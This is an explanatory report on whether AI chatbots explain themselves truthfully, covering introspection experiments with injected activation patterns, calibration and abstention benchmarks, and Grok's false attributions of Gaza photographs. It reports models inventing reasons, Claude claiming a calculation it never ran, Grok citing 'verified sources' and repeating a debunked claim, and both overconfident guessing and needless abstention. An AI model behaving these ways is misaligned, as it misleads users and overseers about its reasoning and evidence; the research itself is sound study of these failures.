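Random matching would score 33%. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, but its explanations were by far the most self-critical. One, for example, included an admission that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. But 108 of its 114 explanations began by thanking the user, so the self-criticism looks like a habit of style. Across all models, only four of the 603 explanations, three of them DeepSeek's, attributed mistakes to the text or the set-up.

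Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself doesn't correspond to how well it judges. This conclusion depends on one striking example, DeepSeek V4. Among the other five models, the three more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often (in 14% to 19% of explanations) than the two less accurate ones (2% to 4%). The count is also crude, because it includes any use of the word.

The study can't show whether self-criticism leads to better answers later. Each session started afresh, so no model had its earlier self-criticism in context when it guessed again. Lee suggests revealing the ages and then showing the model the same answers in a new order, but the model could then copy the ages. A fair test would need new texts by other writers.

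The recorded ages also don't show why a model guessed wrongly, so nobody can say whether what DeepSeek said about stereotypes was true. In one variation, however, Lee did introduce a known cause by describing the texts as coming from "a community-college biology final", and Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Lee didn't count how many explanations in that group mentioned the label. Someone could still count them, since the raw outputs are public, but three texts on one topic would provide only limited evidence.

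### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also look for a cause inside the model instead of planting one. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a final digit of 5 together give 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such examples to copy, so the two skills can develop separately. Anthropic warns that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the calculation may involve more than the two paths.

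Sometimes the steps a model writes down match the ones it computed. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When it gave the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of it. A reader who saw only the two answers could not have told which one described a calculation Claude had done.

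### Can a model notice a planted "thought"?

Such failures leave open whether models have any access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic, in work first released in 2025. He worked with activations, the numbers that a model computes on the way to its next word. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation:

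new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

Before doing so, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to coherently report an injection and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before it wrote the concept's name, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own words.

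Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer (a layer is one stage of the model's computation). In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When Lindsey left out the briefing and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. The test without the briefing is closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot why it made a mistake don't first explain how to look for the cause.

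Another of his experiments is closer to a test of self-explanation. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he had also injected the internal pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, Claude more often said it had meant the word and confabulated a reason why it had come to mind. Its claim of intent therefore depended on a real internal state.

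Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar split in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

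Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, in 29% of trials it also reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still count the effect as real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

Training can also hide what a model is able to detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 follow-up, researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals from Google's Gemma3-27B, suspecting that models learn to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. The original model's "yes" is then always right, but 47% of its denials are wrong:

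0.892 / (0.892 + 1) = 0.47

28% of the altered model's denials are wrong, and 10% of its reports are false alarms. A denial from either model is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Prompting also has a large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave another Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms barely increased.

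Other researchers doubt that detection amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the text, the model's activations, or neither, and asked the model which they had done. Models couldn't reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations. They may have detected that something was odd, but not whether it was in the text or in their activations.

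The two most recent tests are the least encouraging. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight models could tell a real intervention from a sham one, although a simple statistical classifier could do so from the same activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reported on a model with an injected "pain" state that changed its behaviour. Only one way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, and the increase was 2.2 percentage points. Yet in both studies, training a model to report the intervention worked almost perfectly, so the information was there, but ordinary models didn't use it when asked.

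The best evidence that models can report accurately on themselves concerns lasting preferences. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to choose between options such as flats according to random weights, for example by preferring low ceilings. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature. The answers matched the trained weights well, and the models couldn't have inferred them from their earlier choices, which weren't in the context. Practice with feedback made the reports more accurate, even for preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models. This shows that a model can describe how it tends to choose, but models mostly failed to explain why they wrote one particular sentence in the experiments with lists and expert opinions.

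### What would show that an explanation used the real cause

When a model follows the expert's wrong answer but never mentions the expert, its explanation may have had nothing to do with the prompt's sentence about the expert, or it may have drawn on that sentence without naming it. Eftekharizadeh argues that the transcript would be the same in either case, so reading more transcripts can't show which happened. A mention of the expert wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model can find the sentence in the prompt and guess that it mattered, as any reader could.

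Researchers therefore have to look at the computation. The usual evidence takes three forms, and Eftekharizadeh gives an innocent explanation for each:

- Researchers switch off parts of the model and find that a few of them account for most of an effect. Those parts may be needed for writing any fluent text.
- They copy activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining, and the explanation shifts. Any foreign activations might have shifted it.
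- They find a pattern in the activations that predicts which option the expert named. The model may contain that information without using it.

Each test needs a control that keeps the procedure the same but removes the identity of the cause. What counts is the difference:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In the strongest case, a pattern in one model's activations predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and shifting the activations along that pattern changed the explanation more than a random shift did. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the record of the expert's choices and fitted a second pattern in the same way. Shifting the activations along this pattern produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so at most about two-fifths of that effect could have had anything to do with the expert.

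None of the three main models passed. A fourth passed one test, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, and changing the expert's option also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' use of the real cause is "not established". This does not show that the explanations ignored it. For a convincing result, the real intervention would have to beat the scrambled control when both change the activations by the same amount, and the experiment would have to vary only the expert's opinion.

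This standard is demanding but reasonable for anyone who wants to treat a chatbot's explanation of itself as testimony. Users and reporters can't apply it, because it requires access to the model's activations. A company can more easily identify why its chatbot misbehaved, without asking the chatbot, by changing the suspected cause and running the model again, as xAI did when it removed lines from Grok's prompt in July 2025.

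### People invent reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible but wrong reasons for their own behaviour. They too knew the cause in advance. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave the pair's position as the reason.

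Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance between the human findings and their own results, in which a model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites the human findings, but calls the analogy speculative and warns against treating models as if they thought like people. Similar mistakes by people and models don't prove that a similar mechanism produces them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that researchers can't look inside a person to check a stated reason, but can examine a model's internal activity directly.

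Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends chatbots by comparing them with people. Someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that make sense of the answer rather than a list of activations, and no person could list their firing neurons. On this view, people and models both explain at the level of content, and neither has access to its own mechanism.

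Giving a justification instead of the actual cause works well for arithmetic. Carrying the 1 shows why 36 and 59 make 95, even if Claude calculated the sum differently, and a pupil learning addition needs nothing more. But this approach works badly for questions about what happened. A user who asks why Einstein is missing from a list wants to know whether to trust the rest of it, so a sensible reason that played no part in the omission is misleading. Choi requires a justification to fit the facts of its subject, but several false reasons can fit equally well. For example, duplicate photos, an unpaid fee and a stolen password could each explain a closed account.

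### When the cause lies outside the model

In these experiments, the cause of the model's answer was in its notes, prompt, activations or weights, where the model could in principle have reached it. X's reason for suspending Cathy Vogan was in none of these, so Grok couldn't have told her why X suspended her even if it had been able to report every step of its own computation perfectly.

The percentages from these experiments, such as DeepSeek-R1's 5.1% disclosure rate, therefore don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about a bombing or a ban. The experiments do support a more general caution, because models gave orderly, sensible reasons whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the cause. Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment showed the same for a cause outside the model.

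The method of these experiments applies to explanations of unobserved events better than their numerical results do. A tester could give a chatbot the camera seller's question in three versions: with a closure notice citing duplicate photos, with one citing an unpaid fee, and with no notice. If the chatbot gives the photos as the reason in the first version and the fee in the second, its explanation changes with the evidence. Any definite reason it gives in the third is a confabulation. The tester wouldn't need to see inside the model, because all the information it could have about the account would be in the prompt.

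## Whether models know when they have no basis for an explanation

X never told Cathy Vogan which rule she had broken, and Grok couldn't look it up. Grok could still have given her a useful answer by being confident only about the parts it had evidence for. Researchers have several ways to test whether a model's confidence matches its evidence.

### Measuring calibration

They usually start by asking a model to attach a confidence to each answer. They group the answers by stated confidence, work out what share of each group is correct, and take the gap between the two figures. The average gap, with each group weighted by its size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a chatbot explains 100 account closures whose causes the testers know:

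| Stated confidence | Explanations | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 60% | 35 points |
| 75% | 30 | 50% | 25 points |
| 55% | 20 | 50% | 5 points |

0.50 × 35 + 0.30 × 25 + 0.20 × 5 = 26 points

This chatbot is overconfident in every group. Its confidence also gives little help in deciding which explanations to believe, because those it gives with 95% confidence are right only slightly more often than those it gives with 55%. These figures are invented, but *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, reports an error of about 32 points, with many wrong answers given at over 80% confidence.

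A low calibration error doesn't mean the answers are true. In the illustrative example of Grok's suspension, a Grok that always blamed its Gaza posts and gave that explanation a 40% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers were wrong.

None of this works on a single ban such as Vogan's, which would supply only one answer that nobody could check. Collecting hundreds of bans wouldn't help much if platforms didn't disclose most of their reasons. The bans that companies do explain are unusual, since the explanation often follows press attention or a mass error. The explanation may also be too vague to check an answer against. OpenAI blamed its mistaken bans of June 2026 on "an issue", which could equally mean a faulty spam filter or a billing error.

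Testers can get around this by withholding the evidence, as in the version of the camera seller's question with no closure notice, so that the right response is to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) combines four kinds of question that work this way: those about invented subjects, events after the training cutoff, facts that are hard for the model to reach, and context the tester has left out. A question about a private ban is closest to the last kind.

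### Why training and grading reward a guess

Models could abstain when they have no basis for an answer, but they often guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, traces this guessing to two stages of a model's development. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

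In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that how often a model writes false statements is linked to how well it can tell true statements from false ones. Their test is half true statements and half plausible errors, and each statement is classified using the probability the model gives it. The share of false statements the model writes is at least about twice its error rate on that test, apart from some correction terms. If the model can only guess, it gets half the test wrong, and nearly everything it writes on the subject may be false.

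So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The reason a particular person was banned usually doesn't appear in the data at all.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks give developers a reason to train models to guess instead. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing errors. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains.

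They propose a different rule. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the question itself states. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Take a chatbot with a 40% chance of correctly guessing why the marketplace closed the camera seller's account. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess earns 0.4 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the guess earns:

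0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

Abstaining still earns zero and is now the better choice. The two options break even when p equals t, so at this setting the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2.)

The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

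Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so the safeguard would have lowered its score on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The safeguard catches guesses that vary between attempts, but it would miss a wrong reason that a chatbot gives every time.

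### Objections and early adopters

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, argues that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about when it is likely to be wrong. The *Nature* results support this. With penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four leading models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

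Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). New benchmark scoring rules would not change that preference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) says that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of false answers, but don't separate their effects experimentally. Their arithmetic shows which answers a test rewards, but it doesn't measure how many of a chatbot's false explanations result from that reward.

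A third difficulty is choosing the threshold, t. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry, and users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede this difficulty, and also that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out replies such as "I would guess...". They argue that test designers should state which threshold they use, but don't claim that any particular threshold is correct.

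Some 2026 evaluations have adopted parts of the idea:

- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" of one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50%.
- *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer from a company's documents, deducts four points for a wrong answer, so the break-even point is 80%. The test doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it measures how they behave as sold.
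- *I-CALM* (2026) does state the rule: one point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer. Guessing pays there only above 70%.

None of these is among the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, and changing those was the main point of their proposal.

### Permission to abstain

Stating the rule may also work for the wrong reason. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon gave factual questions with a stated threshold to 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

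Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models responded to being given the option to abstain, but hardly at all to the stakes.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability and asked only whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying the rule exactly. The leading models in the *Nature* test did better, mostly abstaining more as the penalty rose. But abstaining more often is weak evidence that a model has taken its chance of being right into account.

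Moon also had a separate program decide whether to give the model's answer, by comparing the model's assessment of that answer with the threshold t. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. The program worked well at t = 0.5 when Moon calibrated it on the test questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia and used it on another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line. A developer who tuned a chatbot's caution on trivia would have little reason to expect the same setting to work for questions about account bans.

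A good test must also detect models that abstain too often, so AbstentionBench, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses, mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones. The benchmark covers six reasons a question may be unanswerable, including missing context. Its original results, as summarized in *EARS* (2026), showed that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain.

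### TRAPSBench

A model that answers without the evidence it needs may not have detected that the evidence was missing, or may have detected this and answered regardless. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), working at Meta, tried to distinguish these possibilities in *TRAPSBench*, using simulated videos of moving objects. They made 1,404 matched pairs, each with one case that has a definite answer and one that doesn't. In the second case, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic motion settles, or the question is unanswerable, for example because it mentions a ball of a colour that isn't there.

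Their score combines accuracy on the answerable half with the difference between two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × (abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

A model scores zero if it always abstains, never abstains, or abstains more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions and 1.5% of the answerable ones. Multiplying its accuracy by the difference between those two rates gives about 0.30. The published figure of 0.292 is the average of its scores on four sets of videos.

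The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient:

| Model | Correct when answerable | Abstained when unanswerable | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 34% |

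Accuracy hardly changed for these five models. Unlike Moon's models, they also stayed selective, abstaining on no more than 5% of answerable questions even with the instruction. They could evidently identify many of the unanswerable questions but didn't abstain on them until the prompt included the instruction.

Pramono and colleagues looked for a difference between answerable and unanswerable cases inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations and tested it on a different set of videos. The classifier ranked a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 57% to 91% of the time, depending on the video sets, where chance is 50%. It did about as well on cases where the model had confidently made up an answer. The researchers chose the best layer for each comparison after seeing the results, which inflates the figures somewhat.

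A classifier can find information that the model never uses, a problem Eftekharizadeh also warned about with explanations. To test whether the model uses the pattern for "unanswerable", Pramono and colleagues added it to the model's activations while it processed answerable videos. Abstention rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer, but only from 0% to 1% when it didn't. The ordinary prompt seems to keep this model from abstaining. This effect was weaker in a second open model and absent in a third.

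*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) built an abstention pattern from question-answering tests and added it to models' activations. Abstention on three sets of unanswerable or doubtful questions rose to between 88% and 98%, far more than with random patterns. But it also rose on small talk, from 8–14% to 64–90%. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", one model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. The pattern had apparently captured a general tendency to abstain. The pattern in *TRAPSBench* could be similar, although the classifier's results show that the models also carry information about which questions are answerable.

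Pramono and colleagues sorted about 100 confabulations from each of six models into three types. In the first, the model invents a premise, such as a collision that the video doesn't show. In the second, it draws an invalid inference from what the video does show. They call the third type "epistemic surrender", presumably a guess made after giving up on the evidence. Invented premises accounted for 87% to 99% of the cases, depending on the model. Grok's claim that xAI had deleted its offending posts would count as an invented premise, since it supplied a fact rather than reasoning badly from known ones.

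Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help models abstain. Models that wrote notes first expressed doubt in 17% to 24% of those notes. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning increased abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt most often, but on one set of unanswerable questions it abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning.

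The models also detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. If the same holds for text, they are less likely to detect the problem with a question like "Why did they close my account?", which is unanswerable only because the record is missing.

### Confidence after the task

Users often ask a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer. A 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study tested whether a model's confidence estimates improve once it has done the task. In the study, described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and four chatbots estimated their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches.

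People and chatbots both predicted higher scores than they got. Trent Cash, the lead author, gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15 and then estimate about 16. The chatbots did not lower their estimates afterwards and, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

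Gemini's result is extreme, since ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. The study also ran over two years and used models that are now old. But like questions about bans, the predictions and sketches had answers that a web search couldn't supply. Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author, thought that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched and been perfectly calibrated.

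Cash still suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. High confidence is much less informative, so if Vogan had asked Grok whether it was sure about the bot filter, a "yes" would have added little to her evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in OpenAI's document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats guidelines as defaults that users or developers can override. According to Kalai and colleagues, it also ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

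That ranking doesn't determine whether to make a guess with a 40% chance of being right, because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Penalties of 0.1 points and 3 points for a wrong answer are both consistent with the ranking. If a right answer earns 1 point, the guess gains 0.34 points on average with the smaller penalty and loses 1.4 with the larger one.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an August update that clarifies how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to questions about account bans. A banned user who asks why a jealous competitor reported her is assuming without evidence that one did, and a chatbot that can't see the platform's records should say so.

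*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should acknowledge a lack of knowledge when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which rules out excessive doubt as well as false certainty. It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, and tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Operators can give Claude another name and restrict its subjects, but they can't have it provide false information that could deceive users.

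Anthropic asks Claude to report the confidence it "actually has", but a model that is certain of a false cause can do this and still mislead the user. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by also asking for uncertainty that is calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution shows how the models actually behave. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, not a claim about present behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how far its models are from that target. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure, which fails the standard set in the constitution.

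### A ban explanation, rewritten

Grok ended up telling Vogan that a change to X's bot filter, "likely meant to snag bots, snared you instead". From the same information, it could have written:

> X bans platform manipulation and spam, but I don't know whether it applied that rule to you. You say that X kept asking you to prove you were human for two weeks before the ban, so an automated system had probably flagged your account. Your copied messages may have triggered the flag, though ten is very few. Someone else trying to log in as you, or a fault in X's software, could also have triggered it. Only X can tell you what happened. Its records should show what the system detected, which rule X applied and whether a person reviewed the decision. You could ask for all three in your appeal, and I suggest keeping your screenshots and emails.

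Vogan could check the first part against X's published rules and the second part against her own memory. The third part gives her questions to ask. The answer gives no percentages, because Grok had no figures on how often each cause leads to a ban like hers.

The scoring rule helps explain why dividing the answer works. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an automated system flagged Vogan's account, and a 60% chance that it did so because of her messages. If a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the broader claim earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and the narrower one earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The chatbot should therefore assert the broader claim and offer the narrower one only as a possibility.

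### The cost of too much hedging

A model that abstains gives up some answers it would have guessed correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on every SimpleQA question, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By abstaining, it had given up about one correct answer for every ten errors it avoided. Few people asking about a ban would accept that many more errors to get so few more correct answers.

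Caution has greater drawbacks in other models. *CalibraRL* found that the model said "I don't know" to some questions it usually got right when it did answer. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. In *TRAPSBench*, inviting Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to say "I don't know" raised its abstention on answerable questions from 3% to 26%.

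For a private ban, the main danger of hedging is that the chatbot stops at "I don't have access to X's records". If Grok had stopped there, its answer would have been true, but Vogan would have missed the significance of the repeated human checks and the advice to keep appealing. If Grok had instead hedged every sentence equally, putting "possibly" before both X's published spam rule and its own theory about the filter, she couldn't have told which she could safely quote in an appeal.

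## How users judge chatbot explanations as sources

An answer that separates known facts from guesses helps only if readers notice the difference. Researchers can watch people use chatbot answers on X, where users question Grok in public, often in the middle of an argument.

### "Is this true?"

Between March and September 2025, X users tagged Grok in 447,083 posts asking for a fact check of somebody else's post, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. The count comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) that also covers Perplexity's account on X. Indicator reports a total of almost 1.4 million requests to both chatbots, however they were phrased, while the paper's abstract reports 1,671,841 requests in English, starting in February. One extra month hardly explains the difference, so the totals may come from different versions of the paper.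 Both sources report that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts.

The researchers compared the chatbots' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's account agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

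When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, the difference was milder, presumably because at least one verdict was mixed or uncertain. A user who checked Grok's verdict with Perplexity would therefore often have received a different one.

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the chatbots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the chatbot, responses to Grok split along party lines, but responses to Perplexity did not. The split matches usage, since people who ask Grok for fact checks are much more likely to be Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. The chatbot's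 name thus affects how people receive a fact check, although it reveals little about what the chatbot found on that claim.

Grok may also be displacing human checkers on Community Notes, X's programme in which users write and rate corrections to posts. In a second working paper, described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project how participation would have continued without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than projected. Anything else that changed on X in those months could have contributed. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but do not claim that Grok caused it.

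### Recruiting Grok for an argument

Many people who question Grok already have a view. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language exchanges between August 15 and November 17, 2025, starting four days after X suspended Grok. They read about a thousand closely, identified ten roles that users expected Grok to play, and had a language model assign one role to each exchange.

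The most common role was "oracle", in which a user simply wants an answer (34.6%). The next most common were "advocate", in which a user wants support for a position (19.4%), "adversary", in which a user disputes what Grok has written (12.2%), and "truth arbiter", in which Grok settles whether a contested claim is true (11.2%). These last three all involve a contested claim and together make up 42.8% of the exchanges.

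Advocate requests often begin with phrases like "isn't it the case that". One user asked Grok what "birds of a feather flock together" meant, then how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another kept asking for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19. These users had chosen their conclusions before they asked, but other people in the thread could easily mistake the replies for independent opinions.

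Some users asked Grok about matters that only X's staff could know, such as why the company had deactivated Grok and why it was, as they believed, censoring their accounts. Mei and colleagues classified about 3% of exchanges as "platform insider" and write that in this role Grok provides information users are "not otherwise privy to". That describes what users expect better than it describes the information Grok has. The researchers don't report checking the replies against X's records, and VICE easily got Grok to produce moderation scores for a field VICE had made up.

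Most of Grok's replies reach few people. Two days after posting, half of them had 20 views or fewer, and 95.2% had no reposts. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. But the mean for Grok's replies was 147 views, so a few must have had many more views than the rest, as did the one blaming Grok's suspension on its Gaza posts. A wrong answer can also reach people who never see Grok's reply, because users repeat it in their own posts.

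### A photograph from Gaza

On August 3, 2025, Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza. X users asked Grok where it came from. Grok answered that the photograph showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. People shared the answer widely and accused Caron of spreading disinformation.

The girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas. Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had photographed her in Gaza City the day before Caron's post (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025, *Grok, is that Gaza?*). Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine.

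The picture was a day old, so no model's training data could have contained it. Without a search, Grok could only match it to older pictures of starving children. It should have said that it didn't recognise the photograph. Instead, it gave a name, an age and a month, details that normally come from someone who has looked them up.

When users challenged the answer, Grok wrote, "I base my answers on verified sources." Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025) reports that when Caron sent proof of where the picture came from, Grok replied that its "first response" was right and that the other references concerned "a different photo". Grok eventually admitted the error, but the next day it again told other users that the picture was from Yemen.

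Caron's accusers themselves added the claim that he meant to deceive people. Even if Grok had been right about Yemen, that would not have shown intent, since people often share old pictures by mistake. Users had earlier accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing another of al-Qattaa's photographs, after Grok dated it to Yemen in 2016.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined two more cases from the same weeks. Grok said a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza was taken on "August 10, 2014, near Sinjar mountain in Iraq". DW traced it through a reverse image search to the Associated Press, whose records named the photographer and gave the date as July 26, 2025. Under a post by the US senator Bernie Sanders, Grok said pictures of a malnourished two-year-old were from Yemen in 2016, and users repeated the claim throughout the thread. Many people used Grok's answers to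 argue that hunger in Gaza was not as bad as reported.

### What makes an explanation convincing

Grok's answers about the photographs suited people who already doubted the reports from Gaza, so this case can't show whether the wording affected how users judged the answers. Researchers can test that in experiments by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same.

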